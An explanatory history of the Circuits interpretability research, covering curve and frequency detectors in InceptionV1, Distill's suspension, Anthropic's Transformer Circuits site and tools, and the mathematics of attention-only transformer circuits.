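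The sixth argument is based on how later layers use the neurons. The later neurons with strong weights from the curve detectors include detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, and they combine the curve detectors as one would expect. A texture detector that merely happened to fire on curved objects would be a poor input for a circle detector. This shows that the network relies on the neurons as curve detectors, but it doesn't rule out a minor use elsewhere.

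### A network with weights set by hand

The last argument relied on a reimplementation of curve detection. It was similar to what software engineers call a "clean-room" program, which is written from a description of what another program does, without consulting its code. Olah set every weight of a small convolutional network by hand, without training it or copying InceptionV1's weights, and Cammarata then extended the network for *Curve Circuits*.

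The design follows the account the two had pieced together from InceptionV1. Gabor filters in the first layers detect short edges. Later layers combine these into rough lines, then into proper lines and early curves, and finally into full curves. Each stage gives positive weights to parts that lie along the tangent of the shape it builds, and each includes rotated copies of its detectors. The network has around 50,000 parameters. Olah estimated that symmetry simplified the curve circuits about fiftyfold, which suggests that a person had to understand something like 1,000 distinct parameters.

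The team showed both sets of neurons the same drawn curves and measured their activations over a range of radii and orientations. The hand-set neurons approximated the trained ones on this test, but did less well beyond it because they lacked the trained network's tolerance of different colours and textures. InceptionV1 therefore does more than the hand-set algorithm, at least in handling the variety of real photographs.

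A working copy is still stronger evidence than a plausible explanation of the weights, because a wrong or incomplete explanation would probably have produced a network that failed. It shows that the algorithm is sufficient to detect curves, though InceptionV1 may contain more than that algorithm. Agreement on drawn curves is also weak evidence about the remaining 45% of the neuron's output on photographs. Olah and colleagues were similarly cautious, concluding from the seven arguments together that curves cause the neurons to fire, that each neuron prefers a different orientation, and that any other stimuli that excite them are rare or have weaker effects.

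### Rotated and mirrored copies

The ten curve detectors are a case of equivariance. A function f is equivariant to a transformation g if transforming the input and then applying f gives the same result as applying f and then transforming the output:

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

Ten evenly spaced curve detectors would be 36 degrees apart. Rotating the image by 36 degrees would then move each neuron's activation to the next neuron in the circle without changing its value. This is only approximately true in InceptionV1, because some families of neurons are missing a copy.

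In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found many such families. Rotated copies are common in the early layers, while mirrored pairs, such as detectors for snouts facing left and right, are more common in the middle layers. Circle detectors come in many sizes, mostly spread over different layers, and some colour detectors differ only in hue. The researchers also included looser cases, such as detectors for the same dog head with a short or a long snout.

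The symmetry extends to the weights. Four early curve detectors and four later ones, each set spaced 90 degrees apart, have 16 connections between them. Each connection is a five-by-five grid, which makes 400 weights in all. If the symmetry were exact, each grid would depend, up to rotation, only on the angle between its two detectors. That angle can be only 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, so four grids would determine all sixteen, and the rest would be rotated versions of these. An early detector excites the later detector with the same orientation and inhibits the one with the opposite orientation. Olah and colleagues picked these detectors because their weights were clean and their spacing even, so most real cases are messier.

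In other circuits, only the outputs or only the inputs come in rotated versions. Neurons that respond to a texture at any angle can feed a family of rotated detectors. A family of rotated detectors can also feed a single neuron that ignores orientation, as when curve detectors at all angles feed a circle detector. The researchers noted that one circuit of the second kind had the same weight pattern as one of the first kind, with inputs and outputs swapped.

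Olah and colleagues also trained a model loosely based on InceptionV1 in which half the neurons had to come in sets of 16 rotated copies and the other half had to be unaffected by rotation. They did not tune the model, and its accuracy was very low. Even so, its version of mixed3b learned counterparts of InceptionV1's detectors for curves, object boundaries, sharp protruding bends and fur that parts in a particular direction. They regarded this as a successful prediction. The design forced the rotated copies, so the evidence is that the model filled its sets with the same kinds of feature as InceptionV1.

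### High-low frequency detectors

Curves may be easy to recognize because people already have the concept. Fifteen neurons in mixed3a are a better test because nobody on the team had expected them. They respond when one side of their patch of the image has fine detail (high spatial frequency) and the other is smooth (low frequency). *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) supports this description with generated images, photographs and drawn patterns. One photograph shows a hummingbird's head feathers against a blurred background. Another shows the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen, so the neurons can also fire at a change of texture within a single object.

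To see how the network builds these detectors, the team used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of numbers with weighted sums of a few patterns. Applied to the incoming weights, it found two groups of neurons, one that responds to fine textures and one that responds to smooth ones, and neither is very sensitive to the angle of the pattern. Every detector combines the same two groups and differs only in the positions where each group excites it. In the next layer, the detectors mainly contribute to boundary detection. Of the 20 neurons in mixed3b with the strongest weights from them, eight help to detect boundaries, and these mostly respond the same way whichever side is smooth. The method leaves out the nonlinear steps between layers, so the article calls it a poor approximation of the model's behaviour but a fair guide to which neurons influence which.

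The team found similar detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. In AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and InceptionV3, the weights again split into a fine-texture group and a smooth-texture group, in near-symmetric arrangements. This comparison came closest to the test of universality that *Zoom In* had called for, but it covers one family of low-level features in a few convolutional classifiers trained on photographs.

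### The catalogue, the tools and larger patterns

The rest of the thread covered whole layers or methods. Its second article, the overview of early vision, sorted the neurons of the first five layers into families. It also described some of the circuits that connect them, including one that detects the absence of colour. Almost all the large weights into that circuit's output neuron are negative, so it fires only when none of the colour detectors below it do. The team based the families on visualizations, photographs and weights, and regarded many of them as categories of convenience. They had studied some neurons for months and others for a few minutes. Many neurons in mixed3b fitted no simple description, because they seemed to be developing into detectors for animal body parts but still responded to much else.

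*Visualizing Weights* (2021) set out the methods behind this work. It compares a network's weights to a compiled program, which is complete but unreadable unless you know what its variables stand for. The team used each neuron's feature visualization in place of a variable name, then displayed the grid of weights between two neurons. The method also works for groups of neurons and, with more approximation, for neurons several layers apart.

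Two articles examined structure at a larger scale. Some layers of InceptionV1 consist of parallel branches that process patches of different sizes, and *Branch Specialization* reports that neurons fall into coherent groups by branch. The curve detectors of mixed3b, for instance, are concentrated in the 5×5 branch. In a commentary quoted in Dynamically Typed's *Three times Distill*, Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes, two neuroscientists at the University of Edinburgh, saw a "striking parallel" with the separate pathways of the human cortex.

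The other, on weight banding, concerned horizontal stripes in the weights of the last convolutional layer. Dynamically Typed reports that Petrov and colleagues found them in InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19 but not in AlexNet. AlexNet is also the only one of the four without global average pooling, which averages each channel over the whole image and so discards position. The researchers proposed that the stripes preserve information about vertical position that pooling would otherwise destroy. Because only one network lacks the stripes, the comparison cannot separate the effect of pooling from that of AlexNet's many other differences.

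Other researchers used the thread as a template for studying convolutional networks. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) credits it with giving strong visual intuition for how simple features combine into complex ones. The paper's own method is pruning, which removes weights to isolate the part of a network that produces a given feature.

### Later tests

The closest re-examination of the curve detectors came in 2024, when Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the five early layers that the thread had catalogued. In mixed3b, Gorton used only the five-by-five branch, where the curve detectors are. Gorton also checked that the model was exactly the one the Circuits team had studied, and found that a widely used conversion of the model had small errors that significantly changed the model's behaviour.

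Some of the directions that the autoencoder found closely matched the known curve neurons when tested with the drawn curves from *Curve Detectors*. Others responded to curves at several of the orientations that had no neuron. This supports the claim that the network represents curves at all orientations, and shows that studying single neurons had missed some of those orientations.

Gorton also examined one of the double curve detectors. The autoencoder split it into three features: one for each of the two orientations and one for both together. Gorton suspected that the third was an error of the method and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties on activity, which force them to use fewer features at a time. As the penalty rose, the double feature weakened and the two single ones grew stronger. This fits the idea that the neuron holds two features in superposition. It also shows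 that the features found depend on a setting the researcher chooses, so they are not a direct reading of the network.

Some families did not need this correction. The boundary detector 3b:376 had looked reasonably clear as a neuron, with a preference for fur on one side, and Gorton's autoencoder split it into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. Gorton presented all of these as examples and did not try to establish systematically how common they were.

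Brains offer another test of universality, since a feature found in both trained networks and brains probably reflects something about images rather than a particular design. Neuroscientists had found curve-detecting cells in animals before the thread began. One team searched for the image that most excited a neuron in a macaque's visual cortex and got a circular shape with lines sticking out of it, which the Circuits researchers considered weak evidence for combing in brains.

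Such matches are weaker evidence than they seem, however, because researchers already knew to look for curves. Olah and colleagues thought the most convincing case would be a feature that people noticed in an artificial network before finding it in an animal. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors to them as a candidate.

### How much of the network remained unexplained

The thread began with the idea that a group could go through InceptionV1 neuron by neuron until they understood all of it. Distill described 10,000 neurons as a number "that a group effort could attack". Olah estimated in 2020 that about 3,000 were well understood, which leaves some 7,000, mostly in the middle and later layers. The articles that study one family of neurons in depth cover far fewer. Together, the ten curve detectors and the fifteen high-low frequency detectors make up 0.25% of the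 network.

Cammarata and his co-authors had expected the curve family to take a week, but it took months. At a rate of one family of ten neurons per month, the whole network would take one person more than eighty years. The team thought this was the wrong comparison because, in its experience, a generated image and a set of photographs were usually enough to grasp a family's main function. Its members had understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance, and the months had gone into details and reusable methods. The team's argument is plausible for families like the curves, where later tests largely confirmed the first impression, but it doesn't apply to polysemantic neurons, for which a first impression is likely to be incomplete.

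The number of neurons is also an imperfect measure of what remains. The team had been unable to categorize one neuron in the second layer, but Gorton's autoencoder broke it down into readable features for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrasts and complex edge patterns.

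## 2021: Distill stops and the work moves to Anthropic

Distill published the last of the nine Circuits articles in April 2021, when most of InceptionV1 was still unexplained. Its editors suspended the journal in July. Olah's next work on circuits came out in December on a website run by his new employer, Anthropic, and dealt with language models instead of image classifiers. The change of venue affected who checked the group's claims, how quickly it could publish and how easily outsiders could repeat its experiments.

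### A journal for explanations

Shan Carter and Chris Olah, who both worked in the Google Brain AI research group, launched Distill on 20 March 2017 with OpenAI, DeepMind and others. In the announcement, *Distill: Supporting Clarity in Machine Learning*, Carter and Olah (2017) argued that notations, analogies and visualizations are central to science, because science is about human understanding as well as new results. No machine learning journal or conference was devoted to such work, and the traditional ones could not display interactive diagrams, so researchers got little academic credit for explaining things well. The founders hoped to change this with a research journal, prizes for outstanding work and tools for building interactive articles.

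In *Distill: An Interactive, Visual Journal for Machine Learning Research*, Michael Nielsen (2017), a member of the journal's steering committee, wrote that the ideal article would let readers change a model inside the page, test a hypothesis and see the result immediately. He acknowledged that this was an aspiration. The first articles explained existing methods, such as attention and a technique for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. Like an ordinary journal, Distill had editors and reviewers. It also used the standard identifiers for scholarly publications, so that Google Scholar would index its articles and authors could get credit for them.

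The Circuits project fitted this model poorly because its natural unit was a short paper on one circuit or one small family of neurons, an unusually narrow topic in machine learning. Distill therefore introduced the "thread", a collection of short articles at an earlier stage than its normal papers, interspersed with critical comments by experts in neighbouring fields. The editors described it as a cross between a Twitter thread, an academic workshop and a book of collected essays. They planned to try two threads before deciding whether the format worked, and thought it might be terrible.

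Outsiders could join through an open Slack channel, where they could propose an article or ask for a small starter project. Researchers who had already written for the thread decided what to include, and an uninvolved editor stepped in only if they disagreed. In practice, Olah's group judged additions to its own thread, so review there was already looser than in the rest of the journal. Despite the open channel, only nine people wrote for the thread.

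### Why the editors stopped

In *Distill Hiatus*, published on 2 July 2021, Distill's editorial team (2021) announced a one-year break that it might extend indefinitely. Olah and Cammarata, who had both written Circuits articles, were two of the four people who drafted the notice. Existing threads could continue, but the Circuits thread gained no more articles.

The most concrete reason Distill stopped was the workload of its volunteer editors. On some early articles, they had spent more than 50 hours, on top of their regular jobs, helping authors with diagrams, prose and the structure of the explanation. The editors compared this to writing a short article of their own. They had since reduced the help they gave, but each article still took significant work, and several volunteers had burned out. Reviews had also become slow, and the process had come to resemble that of the journals Distill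 was supposed to improve on.

The 50 hours cover only the editors' work on certain articles. The editors gave no figure for the authors' hours, though they remarked that many authors did not realize how much effort a Distill article took. *Curve Detectors* is a poor guide to those hours, because Cammarata and his co-authors spent most of their months on it doing research. The 2021 notice is therefore good evidence that interactive articles take a lot of work, but it doesn't give enough information to estimate the total hours for one.

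The editors also thought that mentoring authors conflicted with judging their work. An editor who had spent weeks improving an article might still have to reject it. If the article was accepted, the editor had often contributed enough to deserve authorship, but accepting it would have been a conflict of interest. Few people had both the scientific and the design skills for such work, so editors wrote a sizeable fraction of Distill's articles. Critics took this as a sign that the journal existed to promote its editors. In response, the team held back several editors' articles that it believed were valuable.

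The editors also doubted the original plan. The founders had expected a journal to make universities and other institutions take unconventional publications seriously. After four years, the editors concluded that open-minded institutions judged good work on its merits wherever it appeared, and that a journal did not persuade conservative ones. The founders had also expected a venue to lead more people to write in this style, but the editors now believed that the main obstacle was the effort and rare combination of skills required, which a journal could do little about.

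They considered handing Distill over to others but preferred to preserve it as it was. They recommended self-publishing most papers and kept the Distill template open so that authors could use it on their own sites.

### A site at Anthropic

Ingram recounts that the former OpenAI scientist Dario Amodei founded Anthropic in the same year. According to the bylines, Olah was at OpenAI when *Zoom In* came out in March 2020 and at Anthropic when *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* came out on 22 December 2021. Amodei also co-wrote the later paper, but none of Olah's eight co-authors on the Circuits thread did. The approach therefore reached Anthropic largely through Olah, who had to build a new group around it. Carter joined him later and by April 2024 was helping to write the team's recruitment notices.

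The group published the paper on its own website, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. On the home page, the team asks whether researchers can reverse-engineer transformer language models into computer programs that people can understand, and credits the Distill thread as the inspiration. The team explained that it would previously have submitted such work to Distill, but the journal was on hiatus, so it followed the example of the researcher David Ha, who had published his *World Models* article as a separate website.

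Several features of Distill carried over. The articles were still web pages with interactive figures, and the first paper included a statement of who had done what. Elhage and colleagues also marked the core research and core infrastructure contributors in the author list. This matters because a long list of names at a company can hide a small central group. Outsiders still commented, though now at the team's invitation, and the toy models paper of 2022 included replications by other researchers.

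After the move to Anthropic, the work no longer had an independent editor, and nobody outside the company could reject a paper. At Distill, an article by an editor had at least gone to a colleague at arm's length, and an uninvolved editor could settle disputes in the Circuits thread.

The team also published material that a journal probably would not have accepted. According to the site's feed, as relayed by RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the first new items appeared on 17 December 2021, five days before the paper. They were a set of videos, which the team called very rough informal talks, and a set of exercises that its members had written to better understand how networks implement algorithms in their weights. Students could use the exercises to practise this kind of analysis rather than mostly seeing its results in a finished paper.

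*Distill Hiatus* had described a risk in this arrangement. It said an important function of Distill was to be nobody's "home turf", because readers might think of an article on one organization's blog as mainly that organization's work, and people elsewhere might be less willing to collaborate. It proposed one-off websites that belong to the article rather than to an institution. Anthropic instead put every paper on the same website, which recreated the problem. The home page mentions possible collaborations with other institutions, and there have been some, including the toy models paper with Harvard. But most of the work listed there is Anthropic's own research, and in 2025 the feed also began to include cross-posts from the company's alignment blog.

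### Garcon and PySvelte

The group released descriptions of two of its tools with the first paper. One of them, Garcon, lets researchers inspect the activations of large models. A researcher can load a small network into an interactive notebook, run it on some text and read out any activation. This doesn't work for the largest language models, which don't fit on a single graphics processor or even on one computer. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a server that runs the model across as many processors as it needs while the researcher works from a notebook as before.

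The researcher starts a server by giving it a name and the location of the model. Garcon then offers a list of "probe points", which are named places inside the model, such as the neurons of the MLP in layer 4. The researcher attaches a short function to one of them. As the model processes a text, it passes the numbers at that point to the function, which can do one of two things:

- It can record the numbers and leave them unchanged, which shows what a neuron did.
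- It can return different numbers, which the model uses for the rest of its computation. Setting a neuron to zero in this way, known as ablation, shows what the model's output owes to that neuron.

Because the function runs on the server, it can also summarize the data before sending anything back. Suppose, for illustration, that a layer has 10,000 neurons and a researcher wants the ten strongest activations of each across a million texts of 1,000 tokens. Sending back every activation would mean sending 10 trillion numbers. A function that keeps a running list of the top ten for each neuron returns only 100,000. The team collected dataset examples for neurons in language models this way, as the equivalent of the photographs used for InceptionV1.

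By the end of 2021, the team used Garcon for nearly all its interpretability research, even on models small enough to run in a notebook, because a server that was already running saved the time needed to load a model. Garcon was only about 1,000 lines of code, but it was closely tied to Anthropic's systems for running models on many machines, so the code would not be useful elsewhere. The team therefore described the tool in the hope that other laboratories would build their own, and offered to discuss it with them.

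The research on the new site was less open than Lucid, the group's earlier visualization library. Readers of the Circuits thread could check a claim about a neuron in InceptionV1 themselves, while readers of the new site could repeat the experiments on small models but not those on Anthropic's larger ones.

Anthropic's *PySvelte* was a tool for drawing figures. Researchers train and study neural networks in Python, while interactive web pages use JavaScript. The team called this an awkward mismatch in the tool's documentation, since using either language for the other's job is a serious handicap. With PySvelte, someone who knows web programming writes a figure once, such as a display of which earlier tokens an attention head attends to. Colleagues can then call the figure as a Python function with their own data and publish the result as a web page with one more command. A variant of the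 attention display appears in the first paper.

PySvelte reduced the work needed for each new figure, and only some of the team had to know how to build one. It was less useful to others. The team labelled it "totally unsupported" and archived the code on 23 December 2021, the release date listed in the feed. At least one outside developer used it anyway and published a fork for viewing activations in notebooks.

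The team has since shared more of its tools, so outsiders can now use its methods, though on different models from those in its main papers. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a library for tracing the steps behind a model's output. The library works on popular models whose weights anyone can download, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, hosts an interactive version. Participants in an Anthropic fellowship programme led the project with Decode Research, an outside group.

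### Notes from the lab meeting

In May 2023, the team started a series called *Circuits Updates* for results that were too small or too early for a paper.

The September 2025 instalment of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* opens with the standard request to treat its results like a colleague's talk for "a few minutes at a lab meeting, rather than a mature paper". Anthropic describes the series as monthly, but the feed lists 19 instalments in the 38 months to June 2026.

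In the April 2024 instalment of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, the team published its full recipe for training sparse autoencoders, summarized research by other groups, and proposed a new training method. It reported that the method had produced features about as good as the usual ones in a brief trial, and invited others to develop it further. Tom Henighan, a team member, wrote that researchers might well disprove the superposition hypothesis one day. He compared it to the theory that heat is a fluid, which was wrong but helped to produce the theory of heat engines.

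Some of the notes report weaknesses in the methods they describe. One in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder trained on the average activations of a whole conversation turn instead of on each token. A language model acting as judge picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time using the new features, against 95% using the usual ones. But it preferred the new features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time.

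### The case for and against

Distill's editors had compared self-publication with journal peer review before the new site existed. They granted that peer review can catch errors, save readers from bad papers, give junior researchers feedback and make rival groups engage with each other's criticism. But they doubted that journals were the best way to achieve this. They argued that authors, who have the most at stake in a review, have the least control over it, and that reviewers are overworked and have no reason to hurry. In their view, authors who ask colleagues for comments instead often get faster and more relevant advice.

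The record at Anthropic supports the claim about speed. The feed lists four new items in 2022 and 19 in 2025, although many of these are short notes and the team grew a lot in between. Willison (2025), a software developer outside the field, was delighted that two of the team's papers that year were web pages with interactive diagrams rather than PDFs.

The best evidence on outside review is a July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Gurnee and colleagues reported that language models have a small set of internal representations that the models can put into words and reason with, and compared this set to a theory of conscious access in the brain. Anthropic invited outside experts to comment and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

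Two of the commentators, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, exchanged several rounds of questions with the team while it was still revising the paper. They objected that the paper had not shown the all-or-nothing entry of information that their theory predicts. The team then added an experiment with ambiguous input, in which the later layers settled abruptly on one interpretation. Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, repeated the core findings on a model with open weights. He was persuaded that the representations exist, but not by every detail of the paper's claims about them. He suspected that some results had other explanations or would not hold in other models.

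This is more scrutiny than many journal articles get, and readers can see all of it. But Anthropic chose the commentators, and none of them could have stopped publication. Some were also close to the work. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the theory that inspired the paper, and Nanda was a core research contributor to the site's first paper in 2021.

The Distill editors had argued that peer review is wasted on most papers, because the only people who read them are the few researchers who would review them. They wanted reviewers to concentrate on important and controversial work. Anthropic's papers increasingly fit that description, since journalists write about them and the company has used features from sparse autoencoders in its models' safety documentation.

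Articles in this format still take a lot of work, but different people now do it. Distill's volunteers gave up their evenings to improve other people's articles, while Anthropic's salaried researchers build the figures for their own. A university group that wants to publish in the same way still has to find the time and design skills that Distill's editors thought were the real obstacle.

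## December 2021: a mathematical framework for transformers

In the first paper on Anthropic's site, Elhage and colleagues studied toy transformers, unlike InceptionV1, which was a full-sized classifier that other people had built for practical use. The toy models had at most two layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3, and had attention layers but no MLP layers. The researchers hoped to find patterns in models small enough to understand, and then look for the same patterns in large ones.

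The team left out the MLP layers for two reasons. First, studying attention heads on their own kept the mathematics simple, and convolutional networks have nothing like these heads. An attention layer consists of several heads, each of which computes its own weights over the current and earlier tokens. Second, the team had made little progress with MLP layers, and it called this "a major weakness of our work". It had reason to expect more progress, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which should encourage features to line up with single neurons. But the team found it hard to form any hypothesis about most neurons. The exceptions were neurons about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

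### The residual stream and virtual weights

Every layer of a transformer adds its output to the token's vector, and Elhage and colleagues called this running sum the residual stream. After two layers it is

x₂ = x₀ + (output of layer 1) + (output of layer 2)

where x₀ is the token's embedding. The stream does no processing of its own, and the researchers described it as a communication channel. A layer "reads" from it by multiplying the vector by a matrix of input weights. It "writes" to it by multiplying its own results by a matrix of output weights and adding the product to the sum. Both steps are linear, with no ReLU or similar rule in between.

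Because of this, the individual numbers in the stream have no fixed meaning. Suppose someone applies a rotation R to the whole space, replacing every output matrix W_O with RW_O and every input matrix W_I with W_IRᵀ. Since RᵀR is the identity, each layer reads what it read before and the model makes the same predictions, although nearly every number in the stream has changed. In the paper's terms, the stream has no privileged basis, meaning that the architecture does not make any set of axes special. The Circuits team could ask what channel 379 of a layer detects, but the same question about the 379th number in a residual stream makes little sense. MLP neurons do have a privileged basis, because the activation function treats each one separately and a rotation would change the result.

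Linearity also makes it possible to leave the stream out of the analysis. If layer 1 writes W_O¹a, where a is the vector of its activations, then layer 5 receives W_I⁵W_O¹a from it. The product W_I⁵W_O¹ acts as a set of weights connecting the two layers directly, however many layers lie between them. Elhage and colleagues called these virtual weights. Suppose the stream has two dimensions and a neuron in layer 1 writes (1, 2). Its virtual weight to a layer 5 neuron with input weights (3, −1) is 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1. Its virtual weight to another with input weights (2, −1) is 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0, so it has no direct effect on that neuron.

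Layers can therefore use different parts of the stream without disturbing one another. This is easiest for attention heads, which usually work with only 64 or 128 dimensions of a stream that has hundreds in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, and the team found hints that some components do this. Some MLP neurons, for instance, have output weights that point almost exactly opposite to their input weights, so they subtract what they read.

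Each MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the 25 layers below have therefore produced 100 times as many activations as the stream has dimensions to carry them. The researchers concluded that the layers must communicate in superposition, the subject of their September 2022 paper.

### Where information moves and what moves

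An attention layer is usually described as joining the results of all its heads into one long vector and multiplying that vector by one large matrix. Splitting the matrix into one block per head gives the same answer, and shows that each head adds its own output to the stream independently of the other heads in its layer.

A head has four weight matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. It computes its output for the token at position i in three steps:

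1. It multiplies the token's vector xᵢ by W_Q to get a query, and the vector xⱼ of each token up to position i by W_K to get a key. The dot product of the query and a key is the attention score for that pair.
2. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights A_ij that add up to 1.
3. It multiplies each xⱼ by W_V to get a value, adds up the values in proportion to the weights, and multiplies the sum by W_O.

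Substituting the definitions into one another removes the queries, keys and values. The score for a pair of tokens is xᵢᵀW_QᵀW_Kxⱼ, so the weights for a whole text, the attention pattern, are

A = softmax(xᵀW_QᵀW_Kx)

and the output at position i is

hᵢ = Σⱼ A_ij W_O W_V xⱼ

W_Q and W_K appear only as the product W_QᵀW_K, which the paper writes W_QK, and W_O and W_V only as W_OW_V, or W_OV. The QK circuit sets which tokens a head takes information from. The OV circuit sets what it takes from them and how it writes that to the stream. In the paper's notation the whole head is

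h(x) = (A ⊗ W_OW_V) · x

The symbol ⊗ combines two operations on a table with one vector per token. The matrix to the left of ⊗ mixes information across positions, and the matrix to the right acts on each token's vector separately.

The softmax is the only non-linear step, and it affects only the attention pattern A. Elhage and colleagues therefore proposed a thought experiment in which one runs the model on a text, records every attention pattern, and runs it again with the patterns frozen. In the second run, the output is a linear function of the input tokens. This separates what a model does given its attention patterns from why it has those patterns.

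### One layer as a pair of tables

A transformer with no layers embeds a token and immediately unembeds it:

T = W_U W_E

Here T gives the logits (the scores for each possible next token), W_E is the embedding matrix, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. Information cannot move between positions, so the model can only learn bigram statistics, meaning how often one token follows another.

A model with one attention layer embeds, adds the heads' outputs to the stream and unembeds:

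T = (Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) · (Id ⊗ W_E)

Id is the identity, which leaves its input unchanged, and h runs over the heads. Multiplying out the brackets, just as u(1 + h)e equals ue + uhe, gives

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)

Elhage and colleagues called this path expansion, because each term follows one path from the input tokens to the output. The first term is the direct path, which takes a token's embedding straight to the unembedding and again contributes only bigram statistics, such as "Obama" often following "Barack". Each remaining term belongs to one head. Read from right to left, it embeds a token, passes it through the head's OV circuit and converts the result into scores for the next token, while A^h sets how much each earlier token counts. A layer with 12 heads, the usual number in the paper, gives 13 terms.

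Each head then reduces to two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The expanded QK table, W_Eᵀ W_QK^h W_E, contains the attention score for every pair of current and earlier tokens. The expanded OV table, W_U W_OV^h W_E, shows how much attending to a token raises or lowers the score of every possible next token. Anyone can compute both tables from the weights without running the model.

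Dong and colleagues had already derived the same paths in a study of what attention networks can express. Elhage and colleagues did not claim that the mathematics was new, and saw their contribution as using such observations to reverse-engineer models.

Together the two tables describe what the paper calls skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "A … B C". The current token B attends to an earlier token A, which makes C more likely to come next. In one example, "Israel" appears early in a text, the current token is "K", and the model raises the score of "nes", the next piece of "Knesset". Most of what the heads had learned was simpler copying, in which an attended token raises its own score. Some heads could copy a word even when the tokenizer split it differently the second time. A tokenizer often has a single token for " Ralph" with a leading space but splits "Ralph" without the space into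 "R" and "alph". These heads attended from "R" back to " Ralph" and predicted "alph".

Because the QK and OV tables are separate, a head that helps the model complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" also promotes the wrong pairs, "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Its QK table must give "keep" a high score when the current token is "in" and when it is "at", and its OV table must link "keep" to both "mind" and "bay". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the head puts an attention weight of 0.5 on "keep" in both cases, and that full attention to "keep" would add 4 to the score of each completion. The head then adds 0.5 × 4 = 2 to both "mind" and "bay", whether the current token is "in" or "at". The OV entries for "keep" do not depend on the current token, so the head cannot favour only the right pairs.

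A model could avoid this error by using different heads for the two phrases. It could also lower the score of "bay" after every "in" through the direct path, but it would then make worse predictions in texts where "in bay" is correct. Elhage and colleagues guessed that the model did better overall despite the error. They found many similar errors but did not measure how much these reduced accuracy. They valued the result as an early example of tracing a model's mistake to its weights.

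Skip-trigrams do not describe a one-layer model completely, because the softmax divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens. If two earlier tokens both have a score of 0, each gets half of the attention. Adding a third token with a score of 5 gives that token e⁵ ÷ (e⁵ + 2), or about 99%, and leaves the other two with less than 1% each. A skip-trigram can therefore have a strong effect in one text and almost none in another, depending on a token that is not part of it. A footnote mentions this dependence, but the paper's discussion of skip-trigrams mostly sets it aside.

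The tables are also huge, each with 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The researchers concluded that they understood the one-layer model the way one understands a giant linear regression. No part of the algorithm remained mysterious, but nobody could hold all of it in their head.

### An eigenvalue test for copying

Nobody can read billions of entries, so the team used eigenvalues to get a single number that would show whether a head copies. A vector v is an eigenvector of a matrix M if Mv = λv, where λ is its eigenvalue. When M is a head's expanded OV table, a positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises the scores of the same combination. A head that copies should have mostly positive eigenvalues, whereas a random matrix has about as many negative ones as positive ones. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying to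 a significant degree, which agreed with the team's reading of the largest entries.

The test can mislead. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and the table

| Attended token | Effect on token 1 | Effect on token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | +4 | −2 |
| Token 2 | +3 | −1 |

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive, yet attending to token 2 lowers that token's own score. Positive eigenvalues show only that a table copies on average, because they add up to the total effect of tokens on their own scores, here 4 − 1 = 3. Elhage and colleagues knew of such cases and called positive eigenvalues strong but not conclusive evidence of copying. They also tried other definitions, such as how often a token raises its own score more than any other, but found none they fully trusted.

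### How heads combine

In a model with two attention layers, the heads in the later layer read a stream to which the earlier heads have already written. Elhage and colleagues called this composition, and distinguished three kinds according to which of the later head's matrices picks up the earlier head's output:

- In Q-composition, the output feeds into the query, so it affects what the later head matches.
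- In K-composition, it feeds into the keys, so it affects which tokens provide a match.
- In V-composition, it feeds into the values, so the later head passes on information that the earlier head has already moved.

Q- and K-composition change the later head's attention pattern, while V-composition changes only the information that head moves. In V-composition, the later head moves information that the earlier head has already moved, so the pair acts like one extra head, which the researchers called a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is A^h₂A^h₁ and its OV matrix is W_OV^h₂ W_OV^h₁. For instance, if both heads attend to the previous token, the pair carries information from two tokens back.

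The two-layer model expands as (1 + h₂)(1 + h₁) = 1 + h₁ + h₂ + h₂h₁. With 12 heads in each layer, that gives one direct path, 24 single heads and 12 × 12 = 144 virtual heads.

To test whether the virtual heads mattered, the team ran the model several times with its attention patterns frozen. On one run, it recorded each head's output without adding it to the stream, which left only the direct path. On the next run, it replaced each head's new output with the recorded one, which included every path through a single head but none through two. The change in the model's error between runs measures how much each kind of path contributes. Virtual heads made little difference in this model, although the researchers suspected they would matter more in larger ones.

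The team measured K-composition by multiplying the later head's W_QK by the earlier head's W_OV, then dividing the Frobenius norm of the product (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) by the Frobenius norms of the two matrices. In the original diagram, the only substantial composition was K-composition between one first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token, and several second-layer heads.

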